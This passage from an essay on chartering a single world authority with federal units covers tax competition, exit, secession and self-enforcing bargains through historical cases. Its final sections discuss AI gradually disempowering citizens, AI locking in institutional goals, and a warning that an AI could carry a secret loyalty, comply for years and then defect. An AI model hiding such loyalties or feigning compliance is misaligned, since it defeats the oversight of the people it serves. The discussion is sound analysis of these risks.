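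If the tax is due every year for ten years and the owner pays the moving cost only once, the ceiling on the tax drops to about 2.3 per cent a year. A mine or a field cannot be moved, so the tax on it has no ceiling.

If the centre charges 40 per cent everywhere, on top of the units' taxes, an owner who leaves loses 40 + 2 + 3 = 45, and one who stays loses 40 plus the first unit's tax. That unit still can't take more than 5, but nothing limits the centre. It could charge 90 per cent and moving would be no more attractive, because the owner would pay the same 90 in the new unit.

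The centre still faces a weaker limit when it taxes capital that people have not yet accumulated. If people expect to lose 40 per cent of that capital, they may spend their money now rather than invest it, so a centre that wants revenue in later years has a reason to tax less. That reason disappears if the centre needs the money only once, or if its own machines can produce everything it wants.

Governments can raise the ceiling without a singleton by agreeing not to undercut one another. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large multinational companies. If the rival in the example had to charge at least 15 per cent on capital, the first unit could charge up to 18. But governments must be willing to sign such agreements, and the United States later obtained an exemption from much of this one for its own companies. A unit under a singleton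 could not refuse a minimum tax in this way.

### The five conditions under a singleton

A charter can state all five conditions, but some of them hold only if the centre stands to lose something by breaking them.

| Condition | Is a rule enough? | What it needs from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Separate spheres | Only to define them | Respect for the division |
| Units run their economies | Only to assign the power | Restraint |
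| Common market | Yes, if the centre wants to enforce it | Strength |
| Hard budgets for the units | Mostly | Willingness to refuse a rescue |
| Hard budget for the centre | No | Dependence on money that others can refuse |
| Durable division of authority | No | Something to lose by changing it |

The common market is the easiest condition to meet, because a singleton could abolish an internal tariff in a day. But it could also go too far, as Congress arguably did when it regulated Roscoe Filburn's wheat.

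Refusing a bailout should also be easier for a singleton than for most governments, since it does not need the units' votes. But a kind centre might be unwilling to let people go hungry when their government has borrowed too much, and a unit that expects a rescue will borrow more. The charter could let the centre feed people and keep hospitals open while the unit's lenders take their losses.

China shows how hard such a rule is to keep. The Wire China's *China Must Rein In Local Governments* (2024) argues that decentralisation was essential to the country's early boom, but that further reform requires Beijing to reassert control. Later that year, Beijing announced that local governments could exchange 10 trillion yuan of hidden debt for cheaper official bonds, so they still owe the money but on easier terms than they had agreed to.

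The centre's own budget is a harder problem. Ordinary governments face a limit because lenders can refuse to lend to them and taxpayers can hide or move their money. A centre that issues the world's only currency, and can seize goods from anyone who will not accept it, can fund itself without their consent. The essay from the Hoover Institution suggests that levels of government taxing the same firm restrain one another, because each has an interest in stopping the others from overtaxing it. That gives a unit a reason to object to the centre's tax, but not the means to stop it. The essay also overlooks that each level has its own reason to overtax the firm, because the others bear part of the loss if the firm shrinks.

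### Tax caps, tax collectors and the army

A charter could limit what the centre takes to a fixed share of output. The European Union, for example, may not call on its members for more than 1.4 per cent of their combined national income in a year, plus a temporary 0.6 per cent to back the borrowing for its pandemic recovery fund. The ceiling can rise only if every member agrees. Because the limit is a number, officials could recognise a breach without a legal argument.

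The cap has to cover more than taxes, because the centre could otherwise charge fees, force loans, buy land at a price it sets itself, or print money. If people hold 100 billion in its currency and it prints another 100 billion for itself, prices roughly double, and it has taken half the value of everyone's cash savings. Letting the units issue their own currencies would give people something else to hold, as long as the centre could not ban those currencies.

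The units could also collect the centre's revenue. German states collect income tax for both levels of government, and EU countries collect the Union's customs duties and keep a quarter as payment for the work. To avoid the American Confederation's shortage of money, a charter could require every unit to pay into a common fund. The money would be released each year only if a majority of the units approved, so it would take at least half of them to block it.

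Such a vote is an old way of separating control of money from control of force. From 1689 the English Parliament authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time, so the king could not keep an army for long without summoning Parliament. The US Constitution bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time.

The separation depends on the ruler needing more money than he can raise alone, as the case of Charles I of England shows. In 1634 he began to levy ship money, a charge for the navy, without Parliament's consent. Judges upheld it by seven to five in 1638. Two years later a Scottish army defeated his forces and occupied the north of England, and under the truce he had to pay £850 a day to maintain that army. Only a Parliament could raise that much, so he summoned one, and in 1641 it made ship money illegal.

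A singleton would have no foreign army to pay, as Charles I had to pay the Scots in 1640. The people or machines commanding its forces could take the common fund, and the units' refusal to release the money would stop them only if they cared about the charter. The units would have more leverage if those forces depended on fuel and spare parts that several units supplied each month. But if the units can disarm the centre by stopping deliveries, it may no longer be able to defeat every threat to its supremacy, so a drafter who adds this protection has to accept a centre that is somewhat less than a singleton.

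## Keeping departure and competition between units possible

A person who cannot stop her government from overtaxing her may still be able to leave it. Internal exit means moving from one unit to another under the same centre. In secession, a whole unit withdraws from the centre's authority and takes its unwilling residents with it. A singleton can allow internal exit without losing any supremacy, but it can hardly allow full secession.

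### Tiebout's sorting model

By the mid-1950s, economists had concluded that no market could determine how much a government should spend on public goods such as parks and police, because people gain by understating how much they want these goods and letting others pay. Charles Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, replied that local government was an exception, because people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. Parents may pick a suburb that spends heavily on schools, and golfers may pick one with a municipal course.

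His model makes seven assumptions:

1. People can move freely, and they go wherever the services and taxes suit them best.
2. They know how communities differ.
3. They have many communities to choose from.
4. Nobody has to live near a job. (Everyone might live on dividends.)
5. One community's services do not affect another community.
6. Each community has a best size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land is fixed.
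7. Communities below that size try to attract people, and those above it try to lose them.

Under these conditions, each place ends up with residents who want roughly what it provides, but some people have to accept the nearest substitute. In Tiebout's example, a community of 13,000 people needs 500 yards of beach. If its beach is 600 yards long, the community cannot double in size to take in others with the same tastes.

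Moving costs also discourage departure. In the example of Oates's theorem, a unit lost 9 by getting a service at level 5 instead of 8. A resident who loses the same amount will move to a unit that provides level 8 only if the move costs her less than 9.

Tiebout thought his argument applied "with less force" to American states than to towns. It would apply with even less force to units the size of countries, since there are few of them and moving between them would require most people to find a new job and often to learn a new language. A charter could make sorting easier by encouraging units to pass powers down to towns.

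### Exit, voice and Nozick's framework

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared leaving a failing organisation ("exit") with complaining and trying to change it ("voice"). A threat to leave can make a complaint harder to ignore. But easy exit may weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the state railway's unhappiest customers switched to lorries. Public money covered the railway's losses, so losing these customers put little pressure on its managers.

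Exit therefore restrains a unit's government only if that government needs the people who leave. Some rulers are glad to lose their critics. In 1980 Cuba let about 125,000 people sail to Florida from the port of Mariel. In East Germany, by contrast, the escape of thousands of people through Hungary in 1989 encouraged protests at home that helped to bring down the government within months.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a political order based on exit. He argued that people differ too much for any one community to be best for everyone, so utopia should be a framework in which they can found, join and leave communities. A community may ban private property or require daily prayer, as long as its members choose to stay. The only government above the communities is the minimal state, from which Forethought's nightwatchmen take their name.

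Nozick began by imagining that anyone can create a world and that everyone in it can leave for a world of their own, so nobody could exploit the others for long. He conceded that real communities affect their neighbours, that people have to find out what the alternatives are, and that some communities may keep their children ignorant of them.

### A government built to guarantee exit

Scott Alexander designed an imaginary government around much the same difficulties. In his essay, reprinted as Slate Star Codex Abridged's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard gives groups of like-minded people free ships to an uninhabited archipelago. Some found strict conservative communities and others abolish business regulation. People who want to lose weight found a place where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. The common government, called UniGov, has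 four main tasks:

- It stops wars. Every community contributes to one army, which defeats anyone who invades another community.
- It controls spillovers. UniGov can make a community stop emitting carbon, by force if necessary. It also stops communities from broadcasting to places that do not want their media.
- It informs children. UniGov enforces strict laws on child-rearing, and its representatives teach every child about the other communities and how to ask for a way out.
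- It enables departure. Anyone can get a free ticket from the nearest UniGov embassy. The capital admits everybody, and a large enough group can get a ship to found a new community.

unifixion, in *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, describes UniGov's mandate as a very narrow one, to make all societies respect the right of exit. The purpose may be narrow, but the power extends to every home with a child in it.

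Alexander also suggests a power that could make it harder to leave a community. UniGov would charge extra tax to parents who move to a community with high taxes and expensive schools, then move away once their children have grown up. The Soviet Union similarly made emigrants pay for their higher education in 1972. It stopped collecting the charge the next year under American pressure, but a singleton would have no foreign government to pressure it.

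Alexander does not think his design is practical, because the real world lacks a vast frontier of empty land and few people seem to move for political reasons.

### Whether people move for policy

In *Libertarianism and Federalism*, the law professor Ilya Somin (2014) is more optimistic about what he calls foot voting, which means choosing a government by moving. A single ballot almost never decides an election, so voters have less reason to inform themselves than people who are deciding where to live, whose choice determines which government they get. His main example is the migration of millions of black Americans out of the segregated South. Many were poor and had little schooling, and Southern governments tried to keep information from them, but they still worked out which places would treat them better.

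They also went north for factory jobs, and mixed motives like these make most of the evidence hard to interpret. Somin notes that 57 per cent of the people in New Hampshire, one of the most libertarian states, come from other states. But southern New Hampshire is within commuting distance of Boston.

A change in American tax law provides a cleaner test. Until 2001 a federal tax credit offset most of what states charged on the estates of the very rich, so moving to another state saved them little. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson found that after Congress phased out the credit, the number of the 400 richest Americans living in states with an estate tax fell by about a third compared with other states. Billionaires may be unusual, though. Using tax returns, Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) found that 2.4 per cent of people earning over a million dollars moved to another state in a given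 year, compared with 2.9 per cent of the whole population.

Competition may not require many people to move. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* uses a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of well-informed movers can put pressure on local governments, much as careful shoppers keep prices down for everyone. People who stay benefit if they want the same things as the movers. But if towns compete for movers who want low taxes, a resident who depends on a public clinic may be worse off.

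Most people have good reasons to stay where they are, such as family, friends, property, jobs and language. About 3 per cent of EU citizens live in a member country other than their own, although they have a broad legal right to settle in any of them. Almost a third of people born in the United States live outside the state of their birth. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but language probably explains much of the gap.

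A right to leave is also useless to someone nobody will admit. In 1939 the liner *St Louis* carried more than 900 people, nearly all of them Jewish refugees, from Germany to Cuba. Cuba admitted 28 and the United States refused to take the others, so the ship returned to Europe, where 254 of them later died in the Holocaust. Alexander's communities are also allowed to turn people away, so his capital has to accept everyone. A world charter would need at least one place that does the same.

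Somin concedes that exit does little for landowners, who can leave but cannot take their land. State and local governments have used compulsory purchase to displace hundreds of thousands of Americans. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the US Supreme Court let a city take homes for private development. Telephone companies are also vulnerable, since they cannot leave one state without damaging the rest of their network. Lenders may stop financing property in a unit that exploits property owners, but often too slowly to deter politicians who think only a few years ahead.

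Somin's remedy is strong constitutional protection for property, which he admits is hard to enforce. He expects national governments to single out land less than local ones do, because they can also tax movable assets. This offers little reassurance under a singleton, since no capital can move beyond its reach.

### Races to the bottom

Competition may also push units to cut taxes and rules their own people want to keep, which critics call a race to the bottom. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, says Tiebout's paper has arguably become the main intellectual foundation for tax competition. But Tiebout assumed that nobody needs a job and that communities do not affect one another, so his model is a poor guide to countries competing for factories.

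The history of the American estate tax is some evidence that competing states race to cut taxes. In 1924 Florida banned estate taxes in its constitution to attract wealthy people. Congress responded with a federal credit for state estate taxes, which from 1926 covered up to 80 per cent of the federal tax. Moving to Florida then saved rich people little, because the federal government collected the money that another state would have taken. Florida soon adopted its own estate tax to keep that money. Most states stopped collecting estate taxes after the credit ended, and only about a dozen still do. Many of these taxes lapsed automatically because the states had defined them by the credit, but the legislatures could have restored them.

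However, Moretti and Wilson calculated that most states would collect more from an estate tax than they would lose when billionaires left. Legislatures may therefore have dropped the tax out of exaggerated fear, or because they disliked it. Environmental policy is stronger evidence against a general race to the bottom. The Reagan administration gave the states more control over it in the 1980s, and the economists John List and Shelby Gerking (2000) found that environmental quality did not decline as a result. More than a dozen states have also copied California's strict limits on car emissions instead of undercutting them.

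Somin doubts that races to the bottom are common, and adds that libertarians should welcome them because they would reduce regulation. That won't reassure a unit whose people want the regulation. For taxes, the federal credit is a useful model. The centre levies a tax everywhere and deducts whatever people have paid to their own unit, so a unit can still choose to have no tax but cannot attract anyone by doing so. However, this gives the centre a new tax, which it could later raise for its own purposes.

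### Three rules on secession

The United States does not let a state leave on its own. Southern secessionists shared Calhoun's view that the constitution was a compact among the states, and argued, as FindLaw explains, that any state could therefore withdraw its consent. The Supreme Court rejected this in *Texas v. White* (1869), four years after the Civil War ended. Texas had sued to recover federal bonds that its Confederate government had sold during the war. It could bring the case in the Supreme Court only if it was a state, so the Court had to decide whether it had ever stopped being one. The majority held that it had not, and that a state could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States".

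In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6 per cent to 49.4. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Reference re Secession of Quebec*, the Supreme Court of Canada decided unanimously in August 1998 that Quebec could not leave unilaterally. But the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question. The constitution's text contains no such duty, so the Court derived it in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* from underlying principles such as democracy, federalism and respect for minorities.

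Canada's Supreme Court did not say how large a clear majority for secession must be. Under a law of 2000, the federal House of Commons decides whether the question and the majority are clear. Quebec passed its own law the same year, making one vote more than half enough. A charter can avoid this dispute by stating a number. The constitution of St Kitts and Nevis requires two-thirds, so when 62 per cent of voters in Nevis chose independence in August 1998, the island stayed.

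On 19 October 2026, Alberta voted only on whether to begin the process leading to a binding referendum on separation. About 76 per cent chose to remain in Canada, according to the unofficial count in NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Referendum Results* (2026). Geo News' *Canada's oil-rich Alberta rejects independence bid* (2026) reports that a court had blocked a separatist petition earlier in the year because nobody had properly consulted the First Nations about their treaty rights. Secession can change the position of communities inside the seceding unit without their agreement.

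The European Union lets any member leave without permission. Under Article 50 of its main treaty, a country gives notice, and its membership ends after two years unless the two sides agree on an earlier date or all the governments agree to extend the period. The United Kingdom voted to leave by 52 per cent to 48 in June 2016, gave notice in March 2017 and left in January 2020 after three extensions.

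Leaving the EU was legally simple for the United Kingdom but difficult in other ways. To avoid customs checks on the land border with Ireland, the British government agreed to keep Northern Ireland under many EU rules on goods, which meant checks on goods arriving from Great Britain. Northern Ireland and Scotland had both voted to remain in the EU.

### Sunstein's objection and a reply

In *Constitutionalism and Secession* (1991), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that a constitution should not contain a right to secede. He thought such a right would raise the stakes of everyday political decisions, discourage compromise and reward blackmail, since a region could threaten to leave whenever it wanted more. He thought federalism, entrenched rights and judicial review could deal with the grievances behind most secession movements.

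Alberta has come close to the strategic behaviour he feared. In 2021, 61.7 per cent of its voters supported removing from Canada's constitution the payments that help poorer provinces. According to iHeartRadio's *Alberta barely rejects permanent daylight time; majority supports ending equalization*, the premier claimed that the 1998 ruling on secession obliged the federal government to negotiate. The payments continued, so the tactic achieved little.

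Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, reply that a right to leave can make it possible to form a federation. In a simple version of their model, two units would each produce 10 a year alone, or 30 in total if they federate. The stronger unit controls the federation nine years out of ten. The unit in control proposes how to divide the 30, and the other can accept or cause a deadlock that leaves each with 8.

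The unit in control therefore offers 8 and keeps 22. The weaker unit would average 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 22 = 9.4 by joining, less than the 10 it has on its own, so it refuses. Both would gain from an equal split, but the stronger unit cannot credibly promise one.

Now suppose that each unit can leave at a one-off cost of 1 and values next year's income at nine-tenths of this year's. The stronger unit has to offer about 8.7 to stop the weaker one from leaving. This raises the weaker unit's average to just over 10, so it joins, and neither unit ever leaves.

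Some practical evidence supports this. In February 2016, the other EU governments offered Britain limits on benefits for new migrants and an exemption from "ever closer union", but British voters still chose to leave. In Alberta, some voters used the threat of exit as a form of voice. They told reporters that they had voted for the separation process to express frustration with the federal government, according to KJZZ's *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026).

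A secession clause may persuade a weak unit to join a federation, but it does not make the central government honour the bargain later. Leventoglu and her co-authors find explicit secession clauses in only four national constitutions: Croatia, Ethiopia, Liechtenstein, and St Kitts and Nevis. Ethiopia's clause did not prevent a war between the federal government and the region of Tigray in 2020. Burma's minorities insisted on a right to secede before they joined the new state in 1948, but the army seized power in 1962 and set the constitution aside.

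Leaving it unclear whether units may secede may be worse than either allowing or forbidding it. Ginsburg (2019) reports that where a constitution is ambiguous about secession, secessionist movements gain support and violence increases, but the movements are no more likely to succeed. The charter of a world authority should therefore specify whether and how a unit may leave.

### When nobody can leave the centre

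The reply to Sunstein depends on units losing little by leaving. In the numerical example, the weaker unit would refuse to join if it would lose more than about 1.3 by leaving. A singleton could make that loss as large as it liked by blocking trade or sending troops. Also, if a unit left completely and was free to arm itself, the centre might no longer be a singleton.

A charter could still allow partial secession, in which a unit would leave the centre's taxes, courts and services but remain subject to inspections and the ban on weapons of war. The centre would keep the first of Bostrom's two powers, the ability to defeat any threat, and give up much of the second.

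Bostrom lists several outside checks on a badly run state. Its people may emigrate, competitors may overtake or invade it, and it may adopt foreign technology or reform after seeing a better example. Most of these could still correct a bad unit under a singleton, but none could correct the singleton itself.

After the Alberta vote, disappointed separatist Jour Dain said he was "just going to move", preferably to the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *Alberta rejects independence bid* (2026). Under a singleton he could move to a unit with different laws, but the same centre would still govern him. People would also have no other centre to compare with their own. Units that had partly seceded could provide some of that comparison, because everyone could see whether those units did better without the centre's courts and money.

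Guaranteeing that people can move between units also gives the centre a reason to intervene in every unit. Somin accepts that foot voting may need a central authority to stop units from trapping people. In 1868, for example, the US Supreme Court struck down Nevada's one-dollar tax on every passenger leaving the state by rail or stagecoach. But bad roads, schools that teach only a local language and parents who disapprove of moving also make it harder to leave. A centre with the power to do whatever free movement requires could regulate all three.

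The world authority could also use the power to stop people from leaving a unit. Somin points out that the federal Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 overrode Northern states' efforts to protect people who had escaped from slavery.

A drafter can reduce both risks by listing what the centre may do instead of giving it a general duty to protect exit. The charter could let the centre keep an office in each unit, tell every 12-year-old where the office is, and take anyone who asks to a unit that will admit them. Other units could run most of these offices, since a unit that wants more residents has a reason to help people leave other units. The centre would still need to help people no other unit wants, and to act if a government stationed police outside an office.

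## Keeping the bargain when the centre is far stronger than the units

Units that cannot fully leave a centre have to rely on it to keep its promises. Federal governments have often kept theirs for generations, and political scientists disagree about why. Most of their explanations assume that the centre needs something from the units, but a single world authority might not need anything from them.

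### Armies, parties and elections

The American political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that federations begin as bargains between politicians. Some want to control more territory but cannot or will not conquer their neighbours, so they offer the neighbours a share of power. The neighbours accept because they fear a common enemy or want to profit from a larger army. These motives could help create a singleton while rival powers are still deciding whether to merge, but they disappear once no enemy is left.

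Riker thought the survival of the federal bargain depended mainly on political parties. The Soviet constitution gave the republics extensive rights, including a right to secede, but a single disciplined party governed all of them from Moscow. American state parties chose their own candidates, so a president could not simply order a governor of his own party to give way.

In *Designing Federalism* (2004), Filippov, Ordeshook and Shvetsova argue that constitutional clauses about powers, taxes or secession cannot enforce themselves, and become "parchment barriers" if politicians gain by ignoring them. Well-designed courts and executives help, but somebody still has to want to obey the constitution as a whole. They therefore add a further level of design, which includes the election laws and party rules that determine how politicians win and keep office.

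They prefer a party whose national and local politicians need one another. A senator relies on local activists to bring out voters, and a governor benefits from the party's national reputation, so each loses something by attacking the other's powers. Having many elected offices helps, because politicians who start on a town council learn to work with local allies before they reach the capital. The United States had about half a million elected officials in 1992.

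A world republic could copy this arrangement, but the arrangement would not restrain rulers who never face an election. Filippov and his co-authors limit their theory to democratic federations, though they think similar mechanisms helped the Soviet Union survive for seventy years. If they are right, a party can hold a federation together without protecting its units.

### Why one safeguard is not enough

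Riker also suggested that a federation might last because its citizens become loyal to the union. Bednar (1997), in *Federalisms*, objects that this does not explain where the loyalty comes from or why it fades. In her model, governments may break the rules even when they would all be better off if everyone complied.

Suppose each of two governments can either keep the rules, which adds 0.7 to the income of both, or break them, which adds 1 to its own income alone. If both keep the rules, each gets 1.4, and if both break them, each gets 1. If only one breaks them, it gets 1.7 and the other gets 0.7. Each government therefore does better by breaking the rules, whatever the other does.

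If the governments deal with each other every year and each can see what the other has done, the threat to stop cooperating may keep both honest. In practice they often see only results, and bad weather can make an honest policy look like cheating. Each government therefore has to punish bad results often enough to deter cheating, but not so often that an accident wrecks the federation.

In a later book, *The Robust Federation* (2009), Bednar proposes several safeguards that vary in severity. Other governments can retaliate against a gross violation, but retaliation is too destructive for a small one. Courts, voters, parties and rival branches of the national government can respond more mildly. Each of them makes mistakes, so she wants their work to overlap.

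The benefit of overlapping safeguards depends on how independent they are. If three safeguards each miss 30 per cent of violations, and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 2.7 per cent. If all three rely on the same false report from the centre, they may miss the same violations, which would raise the combined rate to 30 per cent.

### How the units can punish a centre together

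A federation can fail in two opposite ways. A strong centre may overwhelm the units, while a weak one may let them enjoy common services such as defence without paying. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, point out that reducing either danger makes the other worse. An earlier draft by two of them, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, models both dangers at once:

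1. The units choose how much power to give the centre, and agree on the least it must give back to them.
2. Every year, each unit pays its contribution, cheats by paying nothing, or leaves at some cost to itself.
3. The centre learns about some of the cheats. It decides whom to fine and how much to return to the units in services.
4. If the centre returns less than the agreed minimum, the units leave. If it fines a unit that nobody has caught cheating, they all stop paying.

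The last step is the hardest, because units that have lost nothing must act on behalf of one that has. A unit that resists alone is easy to crush, so each will hold back unless it expects the others to join in. De Figueiredo (2005) argues that a constitution can help by settling in advance what counts as a breach. All the units can then react to the same event. This is another reason to prefer a number or a date to a vague clause.

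The centre must also gain from the bargain, by an amount that depends on its discount factor, the value today of receiving 1 next year. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the units can leave freely, the centre must keep at least 10 per cent of their contributions. Otherwise it will do better by taking everything once and losing the units.

The units' position is much worse if a unit that leaves has to pay the centre, as in the draft's formula. If that payment equals one year's contribution, the centre must keep at least 19 per cent to find the bargain worthwhile. That minimum rises to 55 per cent if the payment equals five years' contributions, and to 100 per cent if it equals ten.

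The centre can therefore treat units differently, and it returns the least to those that would find it hardest to leave. A centre that designs the federation will take as much power as the units will tolerate, since more power makes leaving harder. On this model, a single world authority that cared only about revenue would return nothing to units that could not leave.

### Russia's separate deals

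In the 1990s Russia's centre was weak, and regions withheld taxes and passed laws that contradicted the federal constitution. President Boris Yeltsin signed separate power-sharing treaties with 46 of the 89 regions. According to The Moscow Times' *A Brief History of Russian Federalism*, the leaders of Tatarstan and Bashkortostan got much better terms than others in return for personal loyalty, while poorer regions struggled to get money. The Hoover Institution's essay on federalism adds that regional governments had taken much of their authority from Moscow informally.

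This left the regions with no common position to defend, since a region with favourable terms of its own had little reason to risk them for the others. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000 and soon removed the governors from the upper house of parliament. In 2004 he ended their direct election, and in 2017 the treaty with Tatarstan lapsed.

De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that when the centre becomes too strong, it can extract more from the regions, which then no longer benefit from taking part in the federal bargain. Russia fits this account, but oil money is a simpler explanation that also fits. Oil prices rose steeply after 1999, and a government with plenty of oil money depends less on what its regions do. The regions might have lost even if they had all signed the same treaty.

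### What a centre gains by keeping its word

The centre's incentive to keep the bargain depends heavily on how much it needs the units. Suppose the centre earns 10 a year by keeping the bargain. If it breaks the bargain, it seizes 40 at once, but the units withdraw and it earns only 2 a year afterwards.

Let *d* be the centre's discount factor. Keeping the bargain for ever is worth 10 / (1 − *d*), and breaking it is worth 40 + 2*d* / (1 − *d*). The centre does at least as well by keeping it if 38*d* is 30 or more, so *d* must be at least 0.79.

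| Yearly income after breaking the bargain | Lowest discount factor at which the centre complies |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.88 |
| 9.5 | 0.98 |
| 10 | None below 1 |

The centre might still earn 6 if only half of the units withdraw, so poor coordination among them weakens the threat. If it earns 9.5, it can manage almost as well without any of them. A centre that expects to exist for thousands of years might be patient enough to comply even then. But once it can earn 10 alone, patience makes no difference, because it can take the 40 and lose nothing later.

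The centre may also keep its word while preparing to do without the units. Suppose it knows that in ten years its own machines will earn it 10 a year. With any discount factor between 0.79 and 1, it does best to keep its word for nine years and break it in the tenth. Units that expected this would stop paying earlier, but the centre's record would not warn them, because it would show nine years of perfect compliance.

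The centre also has less reason to break the bargain when there is less to seize. At a discount factor of 0.67, it would comply if it could seize only 11 instead of 40, even if it could earn 9.5 alone. Some very weak communities may owe their autonomy to having little that the centre wants.

### Hong Kong, Native American nations and Åland

In 1984 China promised in a treaty with Britain that Hong Kong would keep a high degree of autonomy for 50 years after its return in 1997. At the handover, Hong Kong's economy was about 18 per cent the size of mainland China's. By 2020 it was between 2 and 3 per cent. In 2003 the city's government withdrew a national security bill after about half a million people marched against it. In 2020, after months of mass and sometimes violent protests, Beijing imposed its own security law without asking Hong Kong's legislature. The next year it cut the legislature's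 directly elected seats from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90.

Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs territory and low taxes, and its courts still apply the common law to business disputes. These help China raise foreign capital, which fits the idea that a strong centre keeps the promises it profits from. But Hong Kong's economic decline relative to the mainland cannot fully explain the changes, because the protests had also convinced Beijing that Hong Kong threatened its security. Britain called the changes a breach of the treaty and offered many residents a route to citizenship, but it could not make China comply.

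Native American nations lost their outside allies much earlier. Before 1815 they could bargain with Britain as well as the United States, but afterwards they faced a growing American state alone. This makes their position the closest of the three to that of units under a singleton.

In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills of Dakota for the Sioux. The Sioux could give up more land only if three-quarters of their adult men signed. An army expedition found gold in the hills in 1874. The Sioux had come to depend on food from the government, and Congress then threatened to stop supplying it unless they gave up the hills. Only about 10 per cent of the men signed, and in 1877 Congress took the land anyway.

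The treaty had the kind of consent clause that separates a limit from a revocable grant, but the Sioux could not enforce it. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, including interest. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

Relative strength does not explain everything that happened to these nations. From the 1970s, Congress let them run many of their own schools and clinics, although they were no better able to fight than before. In 2020 the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Creek reservation in Oklahoma still existed for the purposes of criminal law, because Congress had never abolished it. Native activists, sympathetic voters and independent judges brought about these changes. But Congress can still override a treaty with a Native nation by ordinary statute, as the Court ruled in 1903.

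Åland, a group of Swedish-speaking islands with about 30,000 people, has done much better as part of Finland, which has 5.6 million. The islanders wanted to join Sweden after Finland became independent, but in 1921 the League of Nations left them under Finnish rule with guarantees for their language and land. Finland can change Åland's autonomy law only if the islands' parliament agrees by a two-thirds majority. The autonomy has continued since the League dissolved in 1946.

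Finland could easily occupy Åland, but it would gain very little and would damage its relations with Sweden. Swedish speakers elsewhere in Finland also have a party that often joins the national government. Åland shows that a weak unit can be secure for a century when the centre has little to gain from seizing it and must consider both voters and neighbours. A single world authority would have no neighbours, and a charter can only partly limit how much a unit has that is worth taking.

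### Federations under authoritarian rule

Three cases chosen because they are well known can easily mislead. Dardanelli and colleagues provide a broader test by following five federations through changes of regime. They distinguish the units' control over their own institutions from the units' control over policy and money.

According to the Centre on Constitutional Change's *Federalism and Regime Change* (2024), authoritarian rule did the most damage to institutions. It had less effect on policy, especially on who administered it, and the least on money. Some governments in Brazil and Pakistan later restored the elected bodies they had suppressed. Mexico kept elected state governments throughout, but the centre manipulated the elections.

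This is probably because elected governors and assemblies can organise resistance, while an appointed official who runs the schools is useful to any ruler. If so, the number of tasks the centre leaves to the units is poor evidence that the units are safe. A charter-writer should worry more about a centre that starts choosing the units' leaders.

The study also suggests that undemocratic centres do not always centralise. Democratic and undemocratic governments alike tended to take powers from the units when they wanted to direct the economy, and in Latin America both kinds handed administration to the units when they favoured free markets. By 2020 Pakistan's provinces appeared to have more law-making autonomy than the units of any continuously democratic federation in the comparison except Canada. But all these governments still needed people in the units to teach, collect taxes and keep order.

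### States that no longer need their citizens

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI systems replaced people in these roles, governments would have less reason to listen to citizens, who would have less power to make them. This could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion, because each replacement might look sensible by itself.

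In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that rulers who get their income from AI will have little reason to invest in people, much as some oil states neglect schools and industries they do not need for revenue. One of their remedies is to spread AI tools widely so that ordinary people remain economically useful.

Researchers disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when drillers found oil there in 1969, and it has remained one.

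Democracies also support millions of pensioners who no longer work, which is a fair objection to the idea that governments look after only productive people. But pensioners vote, and they have children who work. Norway has oil money, but it still relies on people to command its army and count its ballots. A state in which machines did all of these jobs would be a harder case, and no country has yet been in that position.

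Spreading AI tools would help the units under a singleton only if the tools made the units' output valuable enough for the centre to want it, but were too weak to threaten the centre's supremacy. A centre with better tools might not want the output at all.

### Building the promise into the machine

If the centre no longer depends on the units, changing its goals is another way to make it keep the bargain. A system that valued the charter for its own sake would not count the 40 in the example as a gain. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could hold an institution to a detailed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

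Human institutions drift because their members die, forget and disagree with their predecessors. An AI system's goals are digital information, so its builders could store many copies and correct errors by comparing them. If the charter did not foresee a case, the institution could run a stored copy of the original system and ask how it would interpret the text. The institution could also replace any working system whose answers had drifted from that copy's.

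Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim that such an institution is possible if people can build AI systems with the goals they intend and if most of the world's economic and military powers support it. They do not claim that it would be good. The same methods could preserve a dictator's orders, and a careless phrase in a charter could bind people for as long as a wise one. An amendment rule would help, but the system would then have to distinguish a genuine amendment from one obtained by threats or persuasion.

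The units would also need a way to check what the system values. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) warns that developers could give an AI system a secret loyalty to one person, which it would pass on to the systems it helped to build. Such a system might follow the charter faithfully for years, as the centre in the example did while it waited for its machines. Inspectors from several units would therefore have to examine the system and its training before it was powerful enough to refuse.

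### Rost's six requirements

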